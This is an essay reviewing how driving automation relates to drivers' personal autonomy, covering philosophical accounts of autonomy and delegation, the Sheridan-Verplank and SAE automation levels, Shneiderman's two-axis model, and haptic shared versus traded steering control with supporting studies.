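# Driver autonomy, vehicle autonomy and the delegation of decisions

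## What autonomy, control and delegation mean

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to do some or all of the work of driving a car. Engineers call a vehicle more autonomous the more of that work it can do without a person's help. In philosophy and law, the word has an older use: people are autonomous when they run their own lives. A driver sometimes loses autonomy in this older sense when a car gains it in the engineers' sense, but confusing the two makes it easy to assume that this always happens. Delegation is the practice of letting someone or something else decide or act on one's behalf. It sometimes gives people less say over their own lives, though people often assume that it always does.

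Nadia wants to see her father, who is in a hospital an hour away. She enters the address in a navigation app, and the app picks the route. On the motorway she switches on a lane-keeping system, which turns the steering wheel to hold the car between the painted lines. She still works the pedals, watches the traffic and takes the wheel back when she wants to overtake. (This is level 1 on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, which Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, set out in full.)

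Nadia, the app and the car each make some of the decisions on this trip, so all three could be called autonomous. But the word means something different for Nadia than it does for the app and the car.

### Two senses of autonomy

Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, defines an autonomous entity as one that can govern itself, which covers both people and machines. For machines, he argues, governing comes down to control, as in the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. He distinguishes two grades of machine autonomy. In the demanding sense, an autonomous machine would form a plan for its own life and revise it as it learned. In the milder sense, a machine is autonomous if people cede it a significant degree of control within some domain, and Wheeler puts self-driving cars in this category. Autonomy in this sense is a system's capacity to carry out a task without continuous human input,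 and it does not imply that the system has values of its own.

Personal autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own values and judgement. In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, Battaglia (2026) draws on the moral philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to explain what this requires. The process that produces a person's actions has to respond to reasons. The person also has to have made that process their own, which means understanding how their actions come about and accepting responsibility for them. Battaglia adds that people exercise autonomy among others, and that they can ask one another for explanations. Nadia easily meets these conditions. If her brother rang to say that their father had gone home from hospital, she would turn around, and if he asked why she had not visited on Tuesday, she would owe him an answer. The lane-keeping system would keep the car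 in its lane even if she no longer had a reason to make the trip.

Battaglia and Wheeler disagree about whether this difference is permanent. Battaglia thinks it is, because however sophisticated machines become, they cannot take part in the practice of holding one another to account. Wheeler thinks autonomy comes in degrees, and he borrows three measures of it from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden: how far a system's own experience has shaped its behaviour, how far that behaviour arises from within the system instead of from a designer's program, and how far the system can examine and change its own workings. He doubts that scoring high on all three would amount to full autonomy, but he sees no barrier in principle to a machine achieving it. Their disagreement doesn't affect the case of Nadia's car, because even making its lane-keeping ten times more reliable would not bring it any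 closer to wanting to go somewhere.

So a rise in machine autonomy is not enough to show whether or how the driver's personal autonomy has changed. Control, the power to determine or change what happens, does pass between Nadia and the car. It is always control of something specific, such as speed or destination, and it need not extend to everything that affects the result. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives the example of a footballer taking a free kick, who cannot control the wind but can allow for it and still control the kick.

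### Strategic, tactical and operational decisions

In 1985 the traffic psychologist John Michon sorted driving decisions into three levels, and writers on automated cars still use his scheme. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) gives examples of each. Strategic decisions are about planning the trip, including its purpose, route, vehicle, costs and risks. Tactical decisions are about manoeuvres in traffic, such as overtaking or stopping. Operational decisions are about physically handling the car by pushing the pedals and turning the wheel. Decisions at the higher levels constrain those at the lower ones. Nadia's choice of the hospital is strategic, her decision to pass a lorry is tactical, and the small turn of the wheel to stay in lane is operational.

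She and the machines share both the strategic and operational levels. At the strategic level, she chooses the destination and the app selects the route. At the operational level, the car steers while she presses the pedals.

Engineers usually call the work of driving the "dynamic driving task", a term that covers only the operational and tactical levels. FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated mobility, explicitly excludes scheduling trips and choosing destinations and waypoints. Under this definition, a car could perform the whole driving task and somebody would still have to tell it where to go.

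On Michon's scheme, that is apparently enough for the person to count as in control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, paraphrase the scheme as saying that a vehicle is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations, any one of which is enough. They think this is far too easy to satisfy. A passenger whose car follows only a very general plan, by processes the passenger neither understands nor influences, would still count as in control, and after a crash it might be unclear who should answer for it.

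Their stricter standard, "meaningful human control", requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and somebody involved in designing or using it to understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. The relevant people can include designers and policy-makers as well as the driver, so a car might need less driving from its occupant and yet be under more human control. That seems right, but the extra control might belong to a manufacturer or a road authority, which would leave Nadia no better off. "More human control" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies whose control it is and over what.

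### Three conditions of an autonomous choice

Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, offers a more useful test of whether Nadia is governing her own life. He draws three conditions from the philosopher Joseph Raz. The person must be rational enough to form plans and find the means to carry them out, must have an adequate range of options, and must be independent, which for Raz means free from coercion and manipulation. Danaher widens independence to include freedom from domination. A person is dominated if they live under someone who could interfere at will, so a slave with a kind master is dominated even if the master never gives an order.

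Danaher treats the conditions for autonomy as matters of degree. More of each makes a person more autonomous, but only up to a point. Someone faced with ten million unsorted films may fail to choose any, though experiments disagree about how strong this effect is. Restrictions can even help, as when Danaher wrote his chapter using a program that blocked the apps most likely to distract him.

Nadia is clearly rational. Her range of options is a little less certain because, as Danaher points out, an app that highlights one route can leave its user with only one realistic choice. Independence concerns where a choice comes from, and is easy to confuse with holding the controls, which concerns who carries the choice out.

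If a man with a gun sits beside Nadia and tells her where to drive, she controls the car but does not choose the journey. If she takes a taxi to the hospital, the journey is as much her own choice as if she had driven, though she touches no controls. Danaher gives a less dramatic example of how a driver might be coerced. Some insurers offer better terms to motorists who let software monitor their driving. If refusing came to count heavily against customers when insurers set premiums, the offer could become a coercive threat, even though these motorists do all the driving themselves.

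Other accounts divide autonomy differently but also don't require the person to do the driving. *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* distinguishes procedural independence, which consists of competence and authenticity, from substantive independence, the social conditions that support people in acting on their values. Neither depends on who performs the act. People even give up control on purpose. Wheeler mentions tennis players who flip a racquet to decide who serves first, and he calls this sort of thing "meta-autonomy". It is disputed whether a person who delegates a choice gives up some autonomy over it, but the players are plainly getting what they want.

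A choice may not stay independent, though, even when the person agreed to hand the task over. Danaher warns that such tools never belong wholly to their users, because the companies behind them keep monitoring and altering them, and can abuse users' trust. He worries that people will build up many small dependencies, including on an app for choosing a route, each too trivial to fight over. This worry is more convincing for a life full of such tools than for one drive to a hospital, and much depends on how easily Nadia could manage without the app.

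### What "zero-sum" claims

A relation between two parties is zero-sum when their gains and losses cancel in every outcome. Let Δp be the change in what the person has and Δc the change in what the car has, measured on a common scale. The relation is zero-sum if

Δp + Δc = 0

whatever happens. "Whatever happens" makes this a strong claim. A case in which the car gains and the driver loses does not establish it, while a single case in which both gain, or both lose, refutes it. The definition also needs the common scale, and for machine autonomy and personal autonomy it is hard to say what that would be.

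When people say that the driver loses what the car gains, they may be talking about one control at one instant. At 10:14, either Nadia or the lane-keeping system is setting the angle of the steering wheel. If whoever is setting it scores 1 and the other scores 0, the total is always 1, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. This is true of any control that only one party can work at a time, though some cars let driver and machine steer together, which complicates the scoring. The score also leaves out Nadia's power to override the system by turning the wheel herself.

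Or they may mean the division of tasks, so that each task the car takes on is one fewer for the driver. This would follow if the list of tasks were fixed, but a car that steers and manages its speed under supervision gives the driver the new task of supervising it. Heikoop and colleagues tried to count the behaviours that a newly licensed European driver needs, using driving-test requirements, traffic rules and advanced training courses. For a car with no automation, they counted 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 behaviours for unfamiliar situations, where the driver has to reason out what to do. For a car that steers and manages its speed under supervision, the skills fell to 114 and the rules to 250, but the behaviours for unfamiliar situations rose to 81, so the total barely changed, from 447 to 445. These totals don't measure workload, because the items differ greatly in weight and the researchers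 relied on inference where they found no studies. Still, they suggest that automation does more than move tasks from the driver to the car.

The most ambitious version concerns self-government: the more a car can do on its own, the less its driver lives by their own values and judgement. By Danaher's three conditions, Nadia has lost no self-government at 10:14. She has lost control of the wheel's angle to the car, but she is still going to the hospital because she wants to see her father. She can reason about the trip as well as before, she has the same places to go and ways of getting there, nobody has threatened or tricked her, and she can take the wheel back when she likes.

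Small changes to the story produce the other outcomes that a zero-sum relation rules out. If Nadia had a bad shoulder and would not have risked an hour of steering, the system would let her make a visit she otherwise could not, and both sides would gain. If the app failed in a town she did not know, it could no longer find a route and she might not find the hospital, so both would lose. Inferring that she loses self-government when she gives up the steering wheel requires the further premise that governing one's life is just the sum of the controls one is operating, which hardly anyone believes about travelling by train.

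Some controls still matter to self-government. Santoni de Sio and Fossa accept that more automation sometimes reduces human autonomy, though they deny that it must. They regard driving as partly a moral activity, in which a person shows care or carelessness towards others on the road. They see a problem, for example, with a speed control that the driver could not override even in an emergency. If Nadia's car passed cyclists closer than she thought decent, and she could do nothing about it, she would have lost some of her ability to act on her own values as well as some control of the steering. Whether a loss of control is also a loss of personal autonomy depends on who now controls what, whose choice it is, and whether the person can take the decision back.

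### Delegation, principal, agent and authority

Delegation is authorising another to decide or act on one's behalf within some scope, as Nadia does when she lets the app pick her route. The principal is the person on whose behalf the other acts, here Nadia, and the agent is the one who acts, here the app. (Philosophers also call anyone capable of action an agent, which would include Nadia, but the word is narrower in talk of delegation.) Authority is the scope within which the agent's acts count as the principal's. The app has authority to choose between the motorway and the coast road, but not to send Nadia to a different hospital, because she asked it only to pick a route.

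An agent in this sense may be software. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, describes using a phone's assistant as algorithmic outsourcing, which means getting a "smart" algorithm to do something on the user's behalf. Calling the app an agent doesn't imply that it has values of its own, just as calling the car autonomous doesn't. A friend who chose the route could explain the choice and apologise for a bad one, but on Battaglia's account no app could do either in the sense that matters.

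Delegations also differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. Danaher, writing on outsourcing, borrows Gal's distinction between tools that carry out a stated preference, tools that offer a menu, and tools that predict what the user will want. Nadia might dictate every turn, pick from three suggested routes, or get into the car and find that the app has already predicted where she is going. What she has authorised is much clearer in the first case than in the last.

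Authority to drive a car is separate from control of it, and a person can have one without the other. A thief with Nadia's keys controls her car but has no authority to drive it. A friend she has asked to drive her home has that authority before touching the wheel. Taking a decision back may therefore require two steps, withdrawing authority and regaining control. Nadia can withdraw her friend's authority by saying so, but if the friend drives on, the friend still controls the car.

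## Levels of automation and the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss

Engineers often describe automation with a numbered scale that runs from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything. Each step up transfers some of the work from the person to the machine, so anyone who reads the scale as a measure of control will conclude that the person loses whatever the machine gains. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published the most widely cited scale in 1978, and the car industry now has its own, though both cover less than their reputation suggests.

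### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank were studying underwater robots that people operated from a distance. Their levels describe ways for a person and a computer to divide up one decision. If the decision is which route Nadia should take to the hospital, the levels come out roughly like this:

1. The app offers no help, and Nadia works out the route herself.
2. It lists all the possible routes.
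3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It sets the suggested route if she approves.
6. It gives her a limited time to refuse before it sets the route.
7. It sets the route and then tells her.
8. It sets the route and tells her only if she asks.
9. It sets the route, and the software determines whether she hears about it.
10. It sets the route and ignores her.

Most later writers reproduce a short list of this kind. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the 1978 report and found a three-page table with separate columns for the human's functions and the computer's, joined by arrows. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan and Verplank also expected that better computers would replace some human functions and put greater demands on others, which does not fit well with the idea that a fixed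 amount of work passes from one side to the other. In 2000 Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

The order of the levels is doubtful even for a single decision. Johnson and colleagues point out that whoever filters the options may hold more power than whoever picks from them. If the app shows Nadia three motorway routes and she has no other way of learning about the coast road, she might have less say at level 3 than at level 6 with a full map and time to refuse.

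A trip also involves many decisions. The same app could be at level 4 for choosing the route, level 7 for taking a detour around a traffic jam, and level 1 for deciding whether to visit the hospital. There is no obvious way to average these into one level for the whole trip.

### The SAE levels

The scale for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering association that writes technical standards. The 2021 text is still current, though work on a revision of the joint ISO/SAE edition began in August 2023. The levels apply to features, not whole cars, so one car can offer features at several levels.

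| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the feature can't continue | Where the feature works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited conditions |
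| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

In the three columns about roles, the system gradually replaces the person. If each side gets one point for a role it holds and half a point for a role it shares, the two scores add up to three at every level, so the table's allocation of roles is zero-sum.

On SAE's scale, both the occupant and the system can gain in the step from Level 4 to Level 5. The system can drive on more roads and in more kinds of weather, and the occupant, already a passenger at Level 4, has no driving role left to lose. SAE notes that for someone who cannot drive, only a Level 5 car could meet all the needs that an ordinary car meets for a driver.

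SAE does not claim to measure control. It strongly discourages using the word "control" loosely, partly because saying that a driver "does not have control" could wrongly suggest that people have lost all authority over the car. It also avoids "autonomous", because these systems follow their users' commands rather than governing themselves.

The levels also don't measure how well a feature works. Manufacturers assign them according to the roles they intend for the driver and the system, and SAE says that no set of tests could conclusively determine a feature's level. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still assigned the role of being ready to take over. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean more sophisticated technology either. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but SAE considers a Level 3 feature that can handle open roads, mixed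 traffic and bad weather much harder to build.

A car's level of automation only partly determines whether a person can take back the driving. At Levels 1 to 3, the feature is supposed to disengage as soon as the person asks. At Levels 4 and 5, it may wait, for example until the car has finished a tight bend or left a closely spaced convoy. Occupants' control can also vary within a level, since some Level 4 cars have a steering wheel and pedals, while others might give passengers only an emergency stop lever.

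The SAE levels cover only the dynamic driving task, so classifying a car as Level 4 doesn't identify who chooses its journeys or whose purposes they serve. SAE leaves the choice of journey to the user, but in a ride-hailing or delivery fleet the "user" may be the company that dispatches the cars, and its software may choose times, routes and even destinations for the company's purposes.

### Shneiderman's two axes

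Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks such scales have misled designers. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argued that Sheridan and Verplank's list implied that more automation must mean less human control, and that SAE had adopted this "unnecessary trade-off". *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction* (Sadeghian and Hassenzahl, 2023) quotes a passage from his 2022 book in which he called it a "zero-sum assumption".

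Shneiderman's criticism is about half right when applied to SAE's levels. The driver's role does shrink as the system's role grows. But he criticises a summary of the levels that calls Level 5 "full autonomy" and has the driver controlling everything at Level 0. SAE's 2021 text rejects that vocabulary.

The charge is fairer when applied to how people have used levels of automation. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues recount in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* that the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, considered levels of autonomy as a basis for planning new systems. The board found them unproductive and recommended that the department stop debating their definitions.

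Shneiderman's alternative is a chart with computer automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical. Playing the piano goes in the corner with high control and low automation, because people want to master it themselves. An airbag goes in the opposite corner, because nobody has time to intervene in a crash. Mousetraps are low on both. For complex tasks in changing conditions, Shneiderman wants designs that are high on both, though he thinks full computer control or full human mastery is sometimes better.

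The elevator is one of his examples of combining the two. Software coordinates the cars and opens the doors only at a floor, and backup systems prevent a fall. Passengers choose where to go and can follow their progress on a display, and firefighters have override controls.

He also sees danger at both extremes. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes, so he approves of devices that stop a drunk driver from starting a car. His example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had two fatal crashes. Its MCAS software could push the nose down based on a single sensor. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed that the system could not fail, so the manual didn't mention it and pilots weren't trained to switch to manual override.

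### Placing cruise control, lane keeping and a driverless taxi

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps to a speed the driver has set and slows down behind other vehicles, is at SAE Level 1. "Lane keeping" covers two kinds of system. Lane keeping assistance intervenes briefly in a potentially hazardous situation, so SAE leaves it out of the scale, and a car with only this feature is at Level 0. Nadia's system steers continuously, which SAE calls lane centering and puts at Level 1. A driverless taxi is at Level 4, and *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation…* (Božović, 2026) places Waymo's robotaxis there.

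A car's level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale depends on which decision is being rated. When a lorry ahead slows, adaptive cruise control brakes and the driver finds out by feeling the car slow, which is something like level 7. The driver chose the cruising speed without help, which is level 1. Lane centering is similar, since the system picks each small turn of the wheel while Nadia picks the lane. The taxi would be at level 7 or higher for every manoeuvre, but at level 1 for the destination if the passenger chose it unaided.

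Cruise control belongs above the middle of Shneiderman's chart because he thinks it gives drivers better control over their speed. He also counts lane following among the technologies that augment human abilities. But he says that the self-driving cars of 2020 combined high automation with inadequate human control, and that the goal should be cars with high levels of both automation and human control by 2040.

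If choosing a floor in an elevator counts as substantial human control, choosing a street address in a taxi should too. A taxi passenger may also be able to follow the car's progress and request a stop.

Shneiderman could reply that elevator shafts are closed and standardised, so people need little more than a choice of floor, whereas roads have snow, building works and police officers waving traffic through. He does mention such cases. On that reading, though, the vertical axis measures whether people have enough control for what might go wrong, rather than how much control they have. A passenger would move up the chart if the taxi became more reliable, even without gaining any new controls.

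### Whether the second axis refutes the trade-off

Plotting automation and human control on separate axes doesn't show that every combination of the two is possible. Someone could plot flats in central London by size and cheapness and find none that are both large and cheap. To refute the trade-off, Shneiderman needs real cases where automation rises and human control doesn't fall, with "control" meaning the same thing before and after.

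The elevator is a weaker counterexample to the zero-sum view than it looks, because its high level of automation and the passenger's control apply to different tasks. Elevator attendants used to work the machinery, while passengers named a floor. Automation moved control of the machinery from the attendant to a machine, as the zero-sum view predicts, and left the choice of floor with the passenger.

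Shneiderman's thermostat example is better. Someone who tends a boiler by hand can affect the temperature of a room but can't hold it at 20 degrees all night. With a thermostat, they give up working the boiler but can control the temperature far more exactly. Shneiderman makes a similar point about surgical robots, which let surgeons cut more precisely in places that are hard to reach. These cases refute the trade-off as a general law, because they show that the amount of control over a result is not fixed and that automation can add to the person's share of it.

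So the second axis does change the meaning of "control", from operating a machine to getting the result one wants. That change is legitimate if the writer is open about it, since people usually operate boilers to be warm. It is less helpful when people value the operating itself, as some drivers do, because operating the car is then part of the result they want. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl describe a study in which adaptive cruise control made drivers experience the car as separate from themselves. The drivers found it supportive, but driving meant less to them.

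The axes also lack units, and Shneiderman himself calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. Without such measures, writers place the same technology differently. Shneiderman cites spell checking as automation that preserves user control, while *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) places a word processor with a spell-checker low on both axes.

A more serious objection, from Sadeghian and Hassenzahl, is that Shneiderman's scheme relies on people to monitor automation and occasionally step in, and people are bad at monitoring. A driver who suddenly has to step in has a few seconds to look up, understand the traffic and carry out the right manoeuvre. A car that the chart rates high on human control may therefore give its driver very little control in practice. In their view, human-centred models keep people in control only by limiting what the automation may do, which would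 bring back the trade-off between human control and automation. That seems right for a car that needs watching, but wrong for a thermostat, which can be left alone all winter.

More human control may also make the results worse. Tong reports that teams of people and AI systems tend to do worse than the AI alone at judgement and decision tasks, though they do better at creating content. It is unclear how far this applies to driving, and a person might reasonably accept a somewhat worse result to have a say. But the finding is evidence against Shneiderman's expectation that combining high control with high automation will generally improve performance.

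Finally, as with meaningful human control, the control shown on the chart need not be the driver's. Shneiderman expects less need for driver control in future and more supervision from regional centres, which would manage thousands of cars and adjust their speeds to the weather. Such a system could score high on both axes even if Nadia had no say over her speed.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

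Shneiderman's horizontal axis also combines two kinds of machine autonomy that Bradshaw and colleagues separate. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without outside help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. Mistakes by NASA's early Mars rovers would have been so serious that a large team of engineers managed the rovers closely and never fully used their capacity to act alone. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. Over-trust is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, and the software on the 737 MAX looks like a clear example.

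Self-sufficiency is always relative to a task, and almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues mention cars that competed in a US military contest to drive a set course with no human help. The successful ones were fully autonomous on the course but might have been useless for fetching groceries.

A machine can become more self-sufficient without people losing anything. If an engineer improves Nadia's lane centering so that it can follow faded lines, she can still switch it off as easily as before. For self-directedness, however, the zero-sum view is close to true by definition. The term means freedom from outside control, so giving the machine more of it for any one decision means giving people less control.

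But control can shift to someone other than the driver or the system. Suppose the manufacturer sends out an update that prevents lane centering from working on country roads. The system becomes less self-directed, and Nadia loses an option too. The manufacturer has gained control over both, which we miss if we count only the driver and the system.

The ten levels blur the distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Johnson and colleagues describe a machine that can find options, choose one and carry it out, but waits for a person's instruction or approval at each stage. The machine is fully self-sufficient for the task and has no self-directedness, yet it sits near the middle of the scale and so looks semi-autonomous.

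Their alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine need from each other. The designer lists what each party does at every step and what it depends on the other for. For example, a person asked to approve an action needs to know what the action is, the reasoning behind it and how confident the system is, while the computer needs the approval and any limits on what it may do. A dependency is hard if the task can't proceed without it and soft if it helps but isn't essential, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain.

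The designer can then work out what a change would do. Johnson and colleagues consider letting the computer find options and then select one without waiting for a request. The computer gains autonomy, while the person loses a chance to direct it and no longer sees the options. The designer now knows exactly what the person has lost and can give some of it back, perhaps by keeping the options on a screen. For Nadia's lane centering, the table would include her need to know when the camera is losing sight of the lines.

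Johnson and colleagues support the method with this worked example rather than a trial of competing designs. The method also doesn't settle whose decision should prevail when the person and the machine disagree.

### Tools and teammates

Johnson, Bradshaw and their colleagues want machines to become better "team players". Shneiderman objects to calling computers teammates or partners. He says computers should support what people do, and that people remain responsible for what the technology does.

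The two camps are closer than the slogans suggest. Bradshaw and colleagues also hold that only people can be responsible for consequences and that only people decide how much authority machines get. Both want machines whose behaviour people can understand and predict. They disagree mainly about how much initiative a machine should take and whether coordination between colleagues is a good model for its design.

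Pattie Maes, a computer scientist who debated Shneiderman publicly, said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she still wouldn't fix it, according to Sadeghian and Hassenzahl. She wanted someone else to do it. More control over the repair wouldn't benefit her, and it would be strange to call the lack of it a loss of autonomy.

Tong traces the dispute, which is still going on, to the early 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart imagined it as a means of augmenting human intellect. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, proposes that AI systems can be both tools and collaborators, provided that people keep ultimate authority. Most people on either side could probably accept that, but it doesn't settle what ultimate authority is worth to a driver who has two seconds to use it.

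Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, thinks that asking who is in control misses much of what matters. Parks draws on the ethics of care, a branch of feminist philosophy that begins from people's dependence on one another. In Parks's view, people and machines share autonomy only when the machine's computing ability works together with human attentiveness and the people affected can hold someone to account.

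Parks's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software detected her six seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the safety driver, who wasn't paying adequate attention. Parks describes this as a failure of care, since nobody noticed a vulnerable person. The crash is also a counterexample to the idea that either the driver or the car is always in control. The driver could have braked but didn't, and Uber had prevented the software from doing so.

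Parks suggests that a technology supports human care, rather than replacing it, if the caring interaction could still happen without the technology, even if more slowly or less precisely. A system that alerts a drowsy driver to an unlit cyclist passes this test, because the driver could still have looked out for cyclists without it. But the test gives the wrong answer for people who can't manage alone. If Nadia's shoulder were so bad that she could reach her father only in a car that steered itself, taking the system away would end her visits, so the system would fail the test.

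## Steering and speed controls that driver and car work together

Scales of automation mostly sort driving tasks by whether the driver or the system does them. The lane-keeping systems in many current cars don't fit this neatly, because they push on the steering wheel while the driver is also steering. Engineers call this shared control, meaning that human and machine act on the same task at the same time. In traded control, they hand the task back and forth. Sheridan and Verplank drew the distinction in 1978, in the same report as their ten levels of automation.

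*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) limits shared control to tasks that either the human or the machine could do alone in the right conditions. A warning doesn't count, because a driver who hears a beep still has to decide and act without help. Nor does the computer that keeps an unstable military aircraft in the air, since no pilot could do that alone. A driver can also share one part of the driving with the car and trade another. If Nadia's car nudges the wheel while adaptive cruise control manages the speed, she shares the steering and trades control of the speed.

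### How driver and car share a steering wheel

The usual design is haptic shared control, which works through touch. A camera finds the lane markings, and software calculates the steering wheel angle that would keep the car on its planned path. A motor then applies a torque, or twisting force, towards that angle. The driver feels the torque and either lets the wheel turn or holds it where she wants it. The software checks where the car is heading and calculates again.

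In the simplest version, the torque grows in proportion to the disagreement:

T = k × (θc − θd)

Here θc is the angle the software has calculated, θd is the angle at which the driver is holding the wheel, and k is the stiffness of the assistance. Suppose k is 0.2 newton-metres per degree and the software's angle is 10 degrees to the left of Nadia's. The motor pulls left with 0.2 × 10 = 2 newton-metres, and she has to apply 2 newton-metres to the right to keep the wheel where it is. On an ordinary steering wheel, that takes about as much force at the rim as holding up a litre of water. If she lets the wheel turn 5 degrees left, the pull halves. If she lets go, the wheel turns to the software's angle. If the two angles are the same, the torque is zero.

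So Nadia still determines the angle for as long as she holds on. The designer determines how hard she must work against the motor by choosing the stiffness and the motor's maximum torque. With ten times the stiffness she would have to hold 20 newton-metres, which few people could manage for long, so the car would in effect steer itself rather than share control with her.

Steer-by-wire cars, which need no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the front wheels, allow a different arrangement. The car takes the driver's input and the software's and blends them. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the basic formula:

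u = λh + (1 − λ)c

The car carries out the command u = λh + (1 − λ)c, where h is the driver's input, c is the software's input and λ is the driver's share, between 0 and 1. The two shares always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. If λ is 0.6 and Nadia turns the wheel 10 degrees while the software's input is zero, the car acts on 6 degrees. She would have to turn the wheel nearly 17 degrees to get the 10 she wanted. If both inputs are 10 degrees, the result is 10 degrees whatever λ is, so the size of her share matters only when the inputs differ.

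Blending gives the driver a weaker guarantee than a haptic wheel does. If λ falls to zero, Nadia can still turn the wheel, but this has no effect on the car's direction. In some of the designs that Wang and colleagues review, software adjusts λ during the drive, leaving the driver in control while it classes her steering as safe and taking over when it classes it as dangerous. Whoever defined "dangerous" for that software therefore has a good deal of control over the steering.

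Driver and car conflict only when they have different targets for the same variable at the same moment. They don't conflict if Nadia steers while the car holds its speed, if the car steers on the motorway and she steers in town, or if both steer for the middle of the lane. The choice of variable matters, though, because speed and steering together determine how hard the car corners. A cruise control that holds 100 km/h into a tight bend could prevent a driver who controls only the steering from taking the bend as she intends.

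In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) compare shared control to two people carrying a table. Both can control the table at once if both want it to reach the next room without hitting the door frame. A trolley that replaced one carrier would share control if it sensed obstacles and steered around them, but a plain trolley would only bear the weight. Flemisch and colleagues also want cooperating partners to have a way to settle conflicts. With a haptic steering wheel, whichever of the driver and the car applies more force prevails by default.

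Some engineers model the driver and the car as players in a game. In a non-cooperative game, each pursues its own objective, so the car corrects what the software treats as the driver's mistakes while the driver steers to cancel the corrections. This game isn't zero-sum, since both players can lose if the car leaves the road. In a cooperative game, each takes the other's intended path into account. Nearly all the studies that Wang and colleagues list use non-cooperative models.

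### Six pitfalls of automation

Even if shared control is often harmless, it might be worse than traded control. De Winter and Abbink debated this in front of students for about ten years before writing the argument down, with Petermeijer as a sort of referee. All three accept that automation has six pitfalls, which researchers have mostly studied in traded control.

People who supervise a machine may lose track of what is happening around them or what the machine is set to do. They may also lose skills they no longer practise. The evidence for this loss, known as deskilling, is weaker than its reputation suggests. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people who had learned to keep a model plane level did worse when they returned a year or two later, but they recovered in about 15 minutes. A third problem is unbalanced workload, in which long stretches with little to do end in a sudden emergency.

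The remaining pitfalls concern how people use automation. In behavioural adaptation, they spend its safety benefit on something else, as ships' crews did when they got radar and sailed faster. Misuse is relying on a system more than it deserves, and disuse is leaving off a system that would have helped, often because its false alarms have become annoying. Navigation apps are open to misuse too. De Winter and colleagues cite a review by Lin and others of 158 incidents in which drivers went wrong with satellite navigation, 28% of which involved a death. (These were incidents bad enough to end up in a review, so the figure says little about ordinary trips.)

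### The case for sharing and the case for trading

Abbink blames the pitfalls on traded control rather than on automation itself. He thinks traded control works in airliners because airlines select and train their pilots, and pilots usually have time to react. Drivers are amateurs and have only a few seconds to react. As long as society holds them responsible when the automation fails, he wants them to keep their hands on the wheel and feel what the system is doing. They can then correct it without switching it off and use the same fast reflexes that keep a cyclist upright.

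In his best example, a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, but every driver who had been leaving it to the car ran off the road. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating cues for drivers, reports a smaller benefit from an obstacle-avoidance study by Mulder and Abbink. With 1.4 seconds to contact, drivers hit the obstacle in 15.2% of cases with haptic steering and 21.2% without it.

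De Winter replies that the benefits in ordinary driving are tiny. In a simulator study by Melman and colleagues (2017), drivers on a narrow road strayed from the centre of the lane by 8.7 centimetres on average when steering alone and 7.4 centimetres with haptic assistance. But they also drove faster with the assistance, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, which gives a car about 15% more kinetic energy in a crash. Melman and colleagues prevented this increase in speed by weakening the assistance above a certain speed, which suggests that behavioural adaptation depends on the system's design as much as on the driver. The gain in accuracy was larger on a wider road, where Petermeijer and colleagues (2015) found average deviations of 23 centimetres without assistance and 14 or 16 with it.

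He also doubts that shared steering avoids the pitfalls. If the driver follows the software's path closely, the torque may be too faint to feel, and she may not know whether the system is on. Studies of how people learn movements suggest that physically guiding them can hinder learning, so shared steering might erode skills too. No long-term study has settled whether it does. Yet some engineers are using steering forces to teach. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes an experiment with 48 people recruited to practise race driving on a simulator with a haptic wheel.

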